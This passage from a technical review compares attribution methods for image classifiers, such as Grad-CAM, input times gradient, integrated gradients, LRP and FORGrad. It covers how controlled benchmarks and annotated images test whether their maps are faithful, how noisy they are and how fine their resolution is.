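In DiFull, the methods differ at the last layer too. Grad-CAM marks both copies of the repeated class, although only one can influence the output. Suppose one channel has the value 2 in each of the two matching cells and zero elsewhere, with a gradient of 3 in the connected cell and 0 in the other three. IxG assigns 6 and 0 to the two matching cells, which gives a localisation score of 1. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the four cells to 0.75 and assigns 1.5 to each matching cell, which gives a score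 of 0.5.

The other methods with one weight per channel fail in the same way. IxG, integrated gradients and LayerCAM score almost perfectly at every depth, with small losses from stretching the map across cell borders. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same division between methods using their network that could not use the bottom of the image.

The near-perfect scores are also guaranteed, because the gradient in a disconnected cell is zero. Rao and colleagues therefore call success on DiFull necessary but not sufficient. A method could mark the wrong half of the connected photograph and still score 1. Grad-CAM's failure also depends on the separate classifiers, because marking both copies would be correct for an ordinary ResNet.

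Occlusion does well in DiFull because covering a disconnected cell does not change the output being explained. Its score drops slightly at later layers because a patch of 5 by 5 positions covers more of the coarse grid and more often crosses a border between cells.

RISE does poorly in all three settings and at all depths. Rao and colleagues blame the random masks, because irrelevant pixels get credit when they are visible together with relevant ones. They used 1,000 masks, but a smaller trial with 6,000 masks gave similar results. The scoring rule may also contribute, because RISE gives even irrelevant pixels a positive value. If the right cell averaged 0.6 and the others 0.4, the localisation score would be only 0.33 unless the common background were subtracted first.

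DiPart gives nearly the same results as DiFull. The gradient-based methods do slightly worse at layers closer to the input, where receptive fields cross the cell borders and a narrow strip of the neighbouring cells can receive a score.

### LRP depends on its rules

LRP was the only method with high GridPG scores at the input, and it also scored high at the other two depths. Rao and colleagues first used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers, except the first, which had a special rule. They then replaced z-plus with the gamma rule and varied $\gamma$. LRP localised poorly with values up to 0.01, especially at the input, but well with larger values, including the common choice of 0.25.

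Their suggested explanation makes the high scores less impressive. If only positive contributions count in the convolutional layers, relevance keeps its sign as it passes back towards the input. A good map at the last layer then becomes a good map at the input, even if the layers in between used negative evidence. The localisation score also ignores negative values, so it too favours counting only positive contributions.

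*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) derives how $\gamma$ limits the growth of scores. Let $c$ be the ratio of negative to positive contributions at the unit where this ratio is largest. The total size of the relevance, ignoring signs, can grow in one layer by at most a factor of

$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

For the earlier unit with contributions of 6, 2 and −4, $c$ is 0.5. The factor is 3 with $\gamma = 0$, 2.33 with $\gamma = 0.25$ and 1.67 with $\gamma = 1$. Over ten such layers, the ceilings are about 59,000, 4,800 and 165, respectively. A small $\gamma$ therefore allows very large positive and negative scores that nearly cancel. The same study finds that too large a $\gamma$ makes maps very stable but insensitive.

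No single setting suits every network. *HiLRP* (2026), a version of LRP for vision transformers, usually uses 0.25 but needs a lower value for the deep convolutional parts of hybrid networks. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) tested several rules on 200 pet photographs. In a network with GELU units (a smooth alternative to ReLUs), z-plus lost a median of 45% of the output where two branches of the network join. If both branches contribute negatively, z-plus has no positive input to pass the relevance to. In transformers, it also matters how the method handles attention. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a localisation measure of 0.711 with an LRP-style rule for attention and 0.624 with the ordinary gradient.

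Rao and colleagues also show that z-plus can fail DiFull completely. They insert a layer with two extra units, which collect the activations of all the disconnected cells and pass them on with opposite signs. These contributions cancel, so the network's output doesn't change. Suppose the connected features contribute 5 and the extra units contribute 100 and −100. The z-plus rule excludes the −100 and sends 100/105 of the relevance, about 95%, to cells that cannot affect the output. Under the epsilon rule, the two large shares cancel when they return to the same features. The network is contrived, but it shows that z-plus is not guaranteed to avoid irrelevant pixels.

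### The classifier's training changes the score

A GridPG score also depends on how the last layer was trained. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze ResNet-50 networks pretrained with four different methods and trained a linear classifier on each, using either cross-entropy, which couples the classes through a softmax, or binary cross-entropy, which treats each class separately. The table gives the GridPG scores for LRP.

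| How the frozen network learned | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

The proposed cause is that a softmax's output does not change when the same amount is added to every class's raw score. Adding one fixed vector to the weights of all classes therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. But if that vector responds to fur, fur anywhere in the grid raises the raw score for "bighorn". LRP scored 65.7% on one classifier and 11.9% on another that differed only in this way.

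The two raw scores are different functions of the image, so a faithful map should differ between them, although Gairola and colleagues present the difference as a weakness of attribution methods. In the network with two extra units, by contrast, the raw output stayed the same. Because maps can depend on how the classifier was trained, a fair comparison of methods needs the same classifier as well as the same layer. Binary cross-entropy did not consistently improve results for IxG and Grad-CAM on conventional networks, so the choice of loss could also change the ranking of methods.

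### Networks built by hand

DiFull reveals which cells a network cannot use, but nothing about the pixels inside the connected one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, solved this by setting a network's weights by hand. In their main task, the image contains patches of four colours on a dark grey background, and the network must name the colour with the most pixels. It recognises each colour with an exact detector and counts the matches. For red, green and blue values $r$, $g$ and $b$, the detector is

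$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

where each $I$ equals 1 if the value matches the target exactly and 0 for any other whole number. Every pixel of the winning colour counts as +1, every pixel of a competing colour as −1 (because of the softmax), and the background as 0. Extra channels respond unpredictably to unknown colours, to imitate a trained network's behaviour on unfamiliar images.

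Zhang and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of a map that falls on relevant pixels, and *recall*, the strength of the map on those pixels relative to the true values. A method passed if F1, the harmonic mean of the two, reached 0.5.

Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour. This result was partly guaranteed, because integrated gradients always gives background pixels zero when the baseline matches the background. Nobody knows the right baseline for a photograph.

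DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a black baseline too, so the baseline may be the cause. LIME passed or failed depending on which program segmented the image. Grad-CAM passed for positive evidence when compared with ground truth smoothed to allow for its coarse grid. Its map covered the right pixels well, but stretching the map also blurred it over other pixels.

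In a second task, the target was the remainder after dividing the number of white pixels by a fixed number. The background was black, so a zero baseline was correct. The table gives each method's F1 rank out of eight in each task. F1 is calculated using all relevant pixels in the white-pixel task and only the positive ones in the colour task. The table leaves out a method that searches for the best mask.

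| Method | White pixels | Most common colour |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 | not ranked |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 8 |
| Information bottleneck (adds noise to a hidden layer) | 8 | 2 |
| LIME | not ranked | 1 |

The top three methods in the white-pixel task were practically tied, with near-perfect maps. Integrated gradients then fell to seventh when its baseline was slightly wrong, and the information bottleneck moved from last to second. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the task and settings, even when the correct attribution is known exactly.

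Both tasks also suit shared channel weights. A pixel of a given colour counts the same wherever it is, so neither task has anything like the disconnected copy that makes Grad-CAM fail in DiFull. The results don't include IxG. A detector that drops from 1 to 0 when a colour value changes by one unit is also unlike anything in a trained image classifier.

### Planted evidence in trained networks

Other researchers keep an ordinary trained network and control only the images. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted coloured shapes onto crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same range of backgrounds for all six classes so that the background could not reveal the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. A network might still recognise a square by its corners alone, and the correct map would then highlight only the corners, not the whole square. Domeniconi and colleagues call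 it a reasonable assumption that the network's evidence matches the shape.

Zhang and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. They trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and one at the edge. The network learned to use only the edge objects, and its accuracy fell to chance when only the central ones were visible. The experiment used one image per class, so it doesn't show that the problem is common. *XAI-Units* (2025) concludes that planted evidence gives a trustworthy answer only with handcrafted networks.

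*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) derives its ground truth from the trained network. It extends FunnyBirds, an earlier benchmark of artificial birds with removable parts such as beaks and wings. It defines a part's true importance as the drop in the network's output when that part is removed. Because the images are artificial, the removal leaves no grey hole. Under this definition, a method that cleanly occludes the same parts would automatically be correct, and two wings that can substitute for each other would both count as unimportant.

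Medical images with artificial lesions come closer to real use. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) describes pairs of images, one healthy and one with an artificial lesion, that are identical outside a known mask. For any network, trained or not, the difference in output between the two must come from the pixels inside the mask. A method that explains this difference, such as integrated gradients with the healthy image as its baseline, therefore assigns zero to every pixel outside the mask. A map of the diseased image alone need not be zero there, and it may correctly mark healthy tissue that the network also used.

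## Where the noise comes from and what filtering removes

At the last layer of a ResNet, input times gradient gives the same map as Grad-CAM. At the input, it gives a speckled map in which neighbouring pixels get scores that differ in size and often in sign, with no matching difference in the photograph. The layers in between must cause the speckle, and researchers have traced part of it to particular operations.

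### One winner in every window

On the backward pass, a max-pooling layer sends the whole gradient to the cell that had the largest value in each window. If a gradient of 8 reaches a 2 by 2 window, that cell gets 8 and the other three get 0. Average pooling would give each cell 2. Across the grid, the cells that receive the gradient form a pattern like an irregular checkerboard. Rao and colleagues saw this pattern even at the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, because one max-pooling layer still follows it.

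Strided convolutions, which move the filter more than one cell at a time, leave a more regular pattern. A filter three cells wide that moves two cells at a time covers every second cell twice and the cells between them once. In two dimensions, the filter therefore covers each cell four times, twice or once, and the cell's gradient is a sum of that many terms. A filter one cell wide with the same stride skips three quarters of the grid.

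In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) followed the gradient backwards through a version of ResNet-50. Its fine-grained variation jumped at each downsampling step and stayed about level between steps. A network with random weights showed a similar trend, so the cause is the architecture rather than training. Replacing both the max-pooling and the strided convolutions with average pooling reduced the variation.

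That experiment does not separate the effects of max-pooling and striding. The same group's tests on VGG-16 separate them better, because all of that network's convolutions have a stride of 1. Max-pooling again added fine-grained variation, and average pooling removed some of it. Max-pooling with a stride of 1 also reduced the variation, though a stride of 4 was no worse than a stride of 2.

### Shattered gradients

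Depth also makes gradients irregular in another way. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied a network with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

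"The Shattered Gradients Problem" proves that in a plain network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ with the number of layers $L$. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is on. Before training, a ReLU that is on for one input has an even chance of being on for another, so only a fraction $1/2^L$ of the paths active for one input are also active for the other. The shortcuts in residual networks preserve much more of the correlation. If these networks also use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, the correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$. At 50 layers this is roughly 0.14, compared with less than one in a quadrillion for the plain network.

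The proofs cover fully connected networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. The proofs also compare gradients at different inputs, not at neighbouring pixels of one image. Shattering therefore suggests why the speckle can change when the image barely changes, and why averaging over slightly altered images might help, but it doesn't directly explain why a single map is speckled.

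SmoothGrad does this averaging. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla S(x+\epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Each position's score still comes only from gradients at that position, so SmoothGrad remains a feature-vector-wise method.

### Measuring the speckle

A Fourier transform rewrites a map as a sum of waves, with low frequencies describing broad patches and high frequencies describing changes from pixel to pixel. Muzellec and colleagues measured the strength of each wave in maps for 1,000 images, averaged the results over images and directions, and fitted a line to strength against frequency. The line falls steeply for smooth maps and is nearly flat for speckled ones. Gradient methods had the most strength at high frequencies, removal methods such as RISE had the least, and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++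 were in between.

The order partly follows from how the methods produce their maps. Neither a 7 by 7 map stretched over a photograph nor an average of enlarged 7 by 7 masks can vary from pixel to pixel. Grad-CAM's smoothness probably comes from the layer it uses rather than its averaging of gradients, since that averaging has no effect at the layer just before global average pooling.

Muzellec and colleagues then tested whether the high frequencies carry information. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change $\epsilon$ to the image:

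$$S(x+\epsilon) \approx S(x) + \langle \nabla S(x), \epsilon\rangle$$

One experiment deleted more and more of the gradient's high frequencies and measured how much the prediction error grew. Even when only the lowest frequencies remained, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. A gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient and random noise all did worse. The results suggest that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise.

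This conclusion depends on which changes the test uses, because each wave in the gradient affects the score only through the same wave in $\epsilon$. Brightening every pixel equally changes the score by an amount that depends only on the average gradient, which the filter keeps. A change that follows the speckle would affect the score through the part of the gradient that the filter removes.

### Filtering the gradient

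Muzellec and colleagues propose FORGrad, which deletes all frequencies of the gradient above a cut-off and then computes the map as usual. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method to maximise a faithfulness score. This score is high if adding the top-ranked pixels to an empty image quickly raises the class probability and removing them from the real image quickly lowers it. The table gives the results on ResNet-50.

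| Method | Faithfulness | After FORGrad | Seconds for 100 maps (unfiltered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | not filtered | 5.24 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | not filtered | 368 |
| RISE | 0.41 | not filtered | 626 |

Filtering adds almost no time. Filtered SmoothGrad comes within 0.04 of RISE in about a thirteenth of the time, and filtered integrated gradients matches Grad-CAM.

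In the unfiltered scores, smooth maps do not consistently rank above speckled ones. Input times gradient scores the same as occlusion, which takes about 500 times as long. However, another table in the same paper gives occlusion only 0.17. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image instead of their mean, scores higher than Grad-CAM without mixing positions.

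The gains also come partly from tuning. Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off on 1,280 images and tested it on others, which guards against overfitting to particular images but not to the score. "No filtering" was among the options, so on the tuning images FORGrad could not score worse than the unfiltered method. On a correlation test much like Sensitivity-n, filtering left input times gradient at 0.36 and lowered integrated gradients from 0.39 to 0.38, which they attribute to the test favoring fine-grained maps. When they filled removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, the gain in faithfulness shrank from 0.07 to 0.01 for integrated gradients and from 0.14 to 0.03 for SmoothGrad.

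*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports smaller gains from filtering on ResNet-50, from 0.374 to 0.407 for integrated gradients and from 0.294 to 0.308 for the plain gradient. These gains are uncertain because the unfiltered figures are identical to the averages over four networks that the paper lists elsewhere. Møller and colleagues also trained a second network to produce maps that maximise the score directly, and reached 0.607.

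### Filtering as partial averaging

A filter that keeps only the lowest frequency replaces each channel's gradient with its average over the grid, which is Grad-CAM's weight for that channel. FORGrad applied to input times gradient therefore lies between unfiltered input times gradient and Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, both computed at the input. The cut-off determines how far apart two positions can be and still share a gradient. Because filtering mixes gradients across positions, a filtered method is no longer feature-vector-wise.

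For input times gradient on ResNet-50, the best cut-off was 10 on a scale where 224 means no filtering. This cut-off reduces the gradient from 50,176 independent numbers per colour to a few hundred at most. The filtered map can still look detailed because the last step multiplies the smooth gradient by the pixels. That detail comes from the photograph, so it is not evidence of which details the network used.

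Rao and colleagues blur the finished map instead of the gradient. They replace each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, using bell-shaped (Gaussian) weights in a window K pixels wide with a standard deviation of K/4. Blurring the map keeps its total, apart from losses at the image border, but filtering the gradient can change it. In the earlier example with values (4, 1) and gradients (3, −1), input times gradient gives (12, −1), which adds up to the score of 11. Averaging these results gives (5.5, 5.5), which has the same total. Averaging the gradients first gives (1, 1), and multiplying by the input then gives (4, 1), which adds up to 5. On the faithfulness score, however, Muzellec and colleagues did better by filtering the gradient than by filtering the map, with 0.37 against 0.32 for SmoothGrad.

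### Blurred input maps come to resemble Grad-CAM

On VGG-19, integrated gradients at the input with K = 257 localised better in GridPG than Grad-CAM at the last layer, while also explaining the whole network. Blurring slightly worsened localisation in DiFull, where it spread scores across the borders between cells.

Blurring also made the two methods succeed and fail on the same grids. The rank correlations with last-layer Grad-CAM given earlier were for unblurred maps, and the table shows how they change as the blurring window grows.

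| Window | Integrated gradients, VGG-19 | Integrated gradients, ResNet-152 | IxG, VGG-19 | IxG, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no blurring | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| K = 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| K = 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| K = 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| K = 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Blurring therefore removes much of the difference between the two kinds of map on VGG-19 without changing how the method treats gradients, but it also lowers resolution. With K = 129, the standard deviation is 32 pixels, and Rao and colleagues describe some of the blurred maps as coarser than Grad-CAM's.

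Blurring helps because positive and negative scores cancel. In one picture of a dog and a wolf, the unblurred map for "dog" had strong scores on both animals. After blurring with K = 129, only the dog had a positive total. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the image rather than neighbouring scores, improved localisation less on VGG-11, even with its best noise level and 15 copies per image.

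The resemblance to Grad-CAM has an explanation in the receptive field. Suppose the class score is a sum of local outputs $s_q$, one for each position $q$ of the last feature map, as it is with global average pooling. In a ReLU network without biases, each local output equals the sum of its own input-times-gradient scores over the pixels in its receptive field $R_q$:

$$s_q = \sum_{p \in R_q} x_p \cdot \frac{\partial s_q}{\partial x_p}$$

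Summing the map over a window of that size therefore gives $s_q$, plus some spillover from overlapping neighbouring fields. A Gaussian blur computes a weighted version of this sum. Grad-CAM displays the local outputs at the last layer of such a network, so the blurred input map approaches Grad-CAM's. Rao and colleagues add that this works only if the effective receptive field is small enough for a window to cover it.

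### Why batch normalisation spoils it

Blurring barely improved input times gradient on ResNets (last column of the table). To find out why, Rao and colleagues tested VGG-19 with batch normalisation, and a wider blurring window brought no systematic improvement there either. Since the ordinary VGG-19 did improve, batch normalisation is very likely the cause.

One proposed explanation is that a layer that centres its values around zero makes the signs of the next layer's inputs close to random. The sign of each contribution (an input times its weight) then becomes random too, and the information about whether a feature counts for or against the class moves into the biases, which no map shows.

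Subtracting an average of 10 before a ReLU has the same effect as the bias of −10 in the earlier threshold example. Values of 14 and 10.5 at two places become 4 and 0.5 after the ReLU. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives 4 and 0.5, but input times gradient gives 14 and 10.5, which are much closer in proportion. Blurring averages neighbouring scores, so it can't restore the −10 that input times gradient leaves out. This fits the results for ResNet-152, where blurring tripled the correlation for integrated gradients but hardly changed it for input times gradient.

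### Error or true sensitivity

Backpropagation is exact, so the speckle accurately describes how the network responds to very small changes. Researchers disagree about whether it belongs in an explanation.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the network itself contributes to the noise in gradient maps. A ReLU network's output can change abruptly, sometimes because of a single pixel, and they derive a link between such sharp changes and the high frequencies in its gradient maps. They tested this by training networks that differed only in how smoothly the ReLU bends at zero. On a subset of ImageNet, the average frequency in the gradient maps fell from 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs to 0.202 with a smoothed version. The explanation method was the same, so the change in the maps came from the networks.

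When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the networks fully, the smoother ones were less accurate, which suggests that some of the fine detail is useful for classification. If so, a filtered map would hide something the network relies on. They call the change in average frequency that a method introduces its *explanation gap*. On ResNet-50, the gap was 0.017 for SmoothGrad and 0.130 for Grad-CAM, the largest of the methods they compared.

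This gap is zero for the plain gradient by definition, so it can't show that the plain gradient is a good explanation. It also counts removing a checkerboard as a loss. The checkerboard appears in untrained networks too, so at least part of the speckle doesn't reflect anything the network learned. For Grad-CAM, the measure again mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of using a coarser layer.

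The theory also has limits, since it relies on an idealised model of very wide networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that, in the trained networks they examined, shortcuts changed the high frequencies only slightly, while batch normalisation increased them greatly. They could not yet reconcile this with earlier findings that shortcuts reduce gradient noise.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different sizes of change in mind. In the earlier example max(a, b), with a = 4 and b = 3.99, the gradient correctly assigns no effect to a tiny change in b, but if b rises by 0.02, it receives the whole gradient. The speckle is accurate for changes smaller than 0.01 and misleading for larger ones. Someone studying attacks that alter a few pixels imperceptibly should therefore keep it, but there is good reason to filter it when asking whether the network used the dog's ear.

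### Vision transformers have a different pattern

Filtering helps less on a vision transformer. Muzellec and colleagues found that the score for input times gradient stayed at 0.16, integrated gradients rose slightly from 0.19 to 0.21, and SmoothGrad rose from 0.11 to 0.17. They attribute the smaller benefit to the absence of max-pooling and strided layers inside the transformer. Their results for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, were mixed, with integrated gradients falling from 0.11 to 0.07.

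Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the plain gradient has a lower average frequency for a transformer (0.222) than for ResNet-50 (0.263). SmoothGrad changed the transformer's figure by only 0.001. The smoother GELU units in transformers do not seem to explain the lower frequency, because a transformer trained with ReLUs had a slightly lower frequency than one with GELUs.

Attribution maps for transformers have a regular pattern. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared two ResNets and a transformer, all trained with the same procedure, using gradient-based maps of how a training image influences a test image. Only the transformer's maps had a visible patchwork of 16-by-16-pixel squares. All the pixels in a patch receive their gradient through a single token, which limits the effective resolution to the size of the patch. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar,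 Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, can add a second pattern along the window borders. The paper also benchmarked 13 methods on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace the gradient noise in transformers to the way their layers work. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. In one dimension this is $f(x) = g(x)\,x$, and the product rule splits the gradient in two:

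$$f'(x) = g(x) + g'(x)\,x$$

The first term is the operation the layer applies to this input, and the second is how that operation would change if the input changed. The second term can be much larger than the first. For example, if $g(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, then $g$ stays within 1% of 1, but near $x = 1$ the gradient of $g(x)x$ swings between about −9 and 11.

DAVE keeps only the first term. For a GELU, this replaces the slope $f'(z)$ with $f(z)/z$, as epsilon-LRP does. A grid pattern remains, so DAVE also processes 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates each result back, averages them, and multiplies the average by the input. On the standard transformer ViT-B/16, it scored 60.2% in GridPG, compared with 32.7% for input times gradient, 34.3% for SmoothGrad and 39.9% for integrated gradients. On a newer model, DeiT-III, DAVE scored 65.8%, while the other three scored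 between 30% and 32%.

SmoothGrad's low scores suggest that averaging over noisy copies is not enough when the second term, $g'(x)\,x$, dominates. But this term also contains real influence, because a pixel can matter by changing where the network attends. Wróbel and colleagues expect averaging over altered copies to recover the stable part of that influence. GridPG does not test this, because it measures only which cell the attribution scores fall in.

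## Resolution tested on annotated images and with human viewers

The resolution of an attribution map can mean the number of positions with their own scores, the area of the image that can influence each position, or the sharpness of the map once it is enlarged to the size of the image. Enlarging ResNet-50's 49 scores adds no information. Bilinear upsampling, the usual method, turns a single active position surrounded by zeros into a smooth peak 64 pixels wide at its base, whether the network responded to a whole bird or only to its beak.

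The number of positions sets a limit that is easy to calculate. A target that covers a share $\rho$ of the image fills about

$$n = \rho \, H W$$

positions of a map with $H$ rows and $W$ columns.

| Share of the image | 7 by 7 map | 14 by 14 map | 28 by 28 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 10 | 39 |
| 20% | 10 | 39 | 157 |

Earlier layers have more positions and also smaller receptive fields, so a comparison between layers usually changes both.

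### How many positions a target needs

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues predict that the last layer alone becomes too coarse when a target fills fewer than about four positions. They base this on the *pointing game*, which counts a map as correct if its highest point lies inside the target. A stretched map has its highest point at the centre of a position, so it misses a small target that falls between two centres, however good the channel weights are. They therefore require a target to span at least two positions in each direction, which gives the threshold of four.

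Requiring the target to span two positions is stricter than the argument needs. Cell centres are one position apart, so a square one position wide always contains a centre. A square two positions wide also covers at least one whole cell, wherever it lies on the grid. A square that covers 5% of the image is 1.6 positions wide on a 7 by 7 grid, so it always contains a centre but may not cover a whole cell.

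They tested the prediction on two datasets with targets of very different sizes. In 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, the boxes around the objects cover 44% of the image on average, or about 22 of 49 positions. In 859 brain scans, the outlined tumours cover 3.3% on average, or about 2 of 64 positions. The classifiers were two sizes of EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested their own method, SVD-Fusion CAM. It computes a low-rank map at the last layer and another at a layer with a finer grid (28 by 28 for the photographs, 30 by 30 for the scans), stretches both to the size of the image and takes their weighted average. Combining the two layers raised the success rate in the pointing game by 21.4 percentage points for VOC objects that cover less than 5% of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those that cover more than about a third. Interpolating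 between the VOC results gives a predicted gain of 17.4 points for targets the size of the tumours, and the measured gain was 17.5. They warn against reading too much into such a close match.

To locate the threshold, they compared the combined and single-layer maps on subsets of VOC with smaller and smaller objects. Over the whole dataset, the combined map put slightly less of its score inside the boxes and overlapped them less. For small objects, it did better on both measures. The combined map overtook the single-layer map at an average object size between 6.7% and 9.3% of the image, or 3.3 to 4.5 positions.

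That range contains the predicted four, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The prediction concerns the pointing game, though combining layers improved results there for objects of every size. The effect changed sign only on the other two measures, which the geometric argument doesn't cover.

### Averaging, rank and the second layer

The table separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the extra layer. *Lift* is the localisation score divided by the share of the image that the target covers, so a uniform map has a lift of 1. For an object of average size in VOC, the maximum lift is about 2.25.

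| Map | Lift, brain scans | Lift, VOC | Pointing game, brain scans | Pointing game, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.65 | 1.53 | 19.9% | 89.0% |
| HiResCAM, last layer | 2.02 | 1.63 | 25.4% | 91.4% |
| Low-rank, last layer | 2.19 | 1.72 | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| Low-rank, two layers | 2.31 | 1.71 | 43.3% | 94.7% |

At the last layer, leaving out the averaging improves lift on both datasets, and the low-rank weights improve it slightly more. In the pointing game, HiResCAM and the single-layer low-rank map score almost the same, so nearly all of the final method's advantage over HiResCAM (43.3% against 25.4% on brain scans) comes from its second layer, which HiResCAM was tested without.

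Adding a second layer does not help every method. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also combined layers for SVD-Grad-CAM, which reduces each channel's gradient to a single weight, and its success rate on brain scans fell from 20.5% to 18.7%. A finer grid seems to need weights that vary by position, probably because an early channel responds to similar edges all over the scan. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they chose the layers and their proportions to suit it. They used separate images to make that choice, which reduces the risk of overfitting to the test images but does not remove this bias.

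Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the low-rank weights all coincide directly before global average pooling, so their differences at the last layer also need explaining. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compute their explanations at the deepest convolutional layer, before its activation function. In a standard EfficientNet, batch normalisation and the Swish nonlinearity come between that point and the pooling. Swish leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero.

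Suppose, leaving out batch normalisation and constant factors, that a channel has the values 5 and −5 at two positions and a class weight of 1. After Swish the values are 4.97 and −0.03, and these are the contributions to the class score. The slopes of Swish at the two positions are 1.03 and −0.03. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its slope and gives 5.13 and 0.13, which are close to the contributions. Grad-CAM averages the slopes to 0.5 and gives 2.5 and −2.5, so a position that contributes almost nothing appears as strong evidence against the class. If both methods used the values after Swish instead, they would give 4.97 and −0.03.

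If the two classifiers kept the standard ending, the three single-layer maps differ only because of this nonlinearity, and measuring one step later would remove the differences. The lifts of 1.65 and 2.02 would still measure the effect of averaging at that point in the network, but they would not be evidence that a Grad-CAM user has to accept the lower figure.

### Small tumours and blurred edges

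Pituitary tumours cover 1.4% of the scan on average and fill 0.9 positions of the last layer. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of these scans, about as often as a random point would. The rate was 5.7% for HiResCAM, 7.3% for the single-layer low-rank map and 27.7% for the two-layer version. Such a tumour fills about 13 positions on the finer grid, which is ample, but the two-layer version still missed it in most scans.

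Gliomas and meningiomas, two other kinds of tumour, fill similar numbers of positions (2.5 and 3.0), but the two-layer map had a lift of 1.73 on gliomas and 4.20 on meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that meningiomas have sharp margins, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling around them. A network could reasonably use that swelling to recognise a glioma. A faithful map would then mark tissue outside the tumour's outline, which would lower its lift. Lift can therefore depend on where the network's evidence lies, as well as on how many positions the tumour fills.

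### A less faithful map can fit the object better

Draelos and Carin used the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC to measure faithfulness and, separately, how well the maps fit the object. HiResCAM's map is exact for their variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, so the distance between it and Grad-CAM's map measures Grad-CAM's error. On the ResNet-34 variant, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

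They then measured *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the map and the object's outline divided by the total area they cover. This requires a cut-off to turn the map into a yes-or-no mask, and they chose the best cut-off for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM scored 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1% on the ResNet-34 variant. The scores were closer on the DenseNet-121 variant, at 29.4% for Grad-CAM and 28.9% for HiResCAM, and HiResCAM scored higher for nine of the 20 classes.

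The two measures do not vary together. Grad-CAM was furthest from the network's evidence on aeroplanes, where both methods had an overlap of 36.0%. Grad-CAM was closest on sofas, where its overlap exceeded the other method's by the most, 36.3% to 28.3%.

People also saw the difference in shape. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet-34 variant, without saying which method had made which map. Five workers compared each pair on size, smoothness and focus on the named object, which gave 3,750 judgements from 42 people. Workers chose Grad-CAM's map more often than HiResCAM's as the bigger one in 16 of the 20 classes, as the smoother or rounder one in all 20, and as the one more focused on the object in all but buses and potted plants. The figures for single classes are rough because each class had only about a dozen pairs on average.

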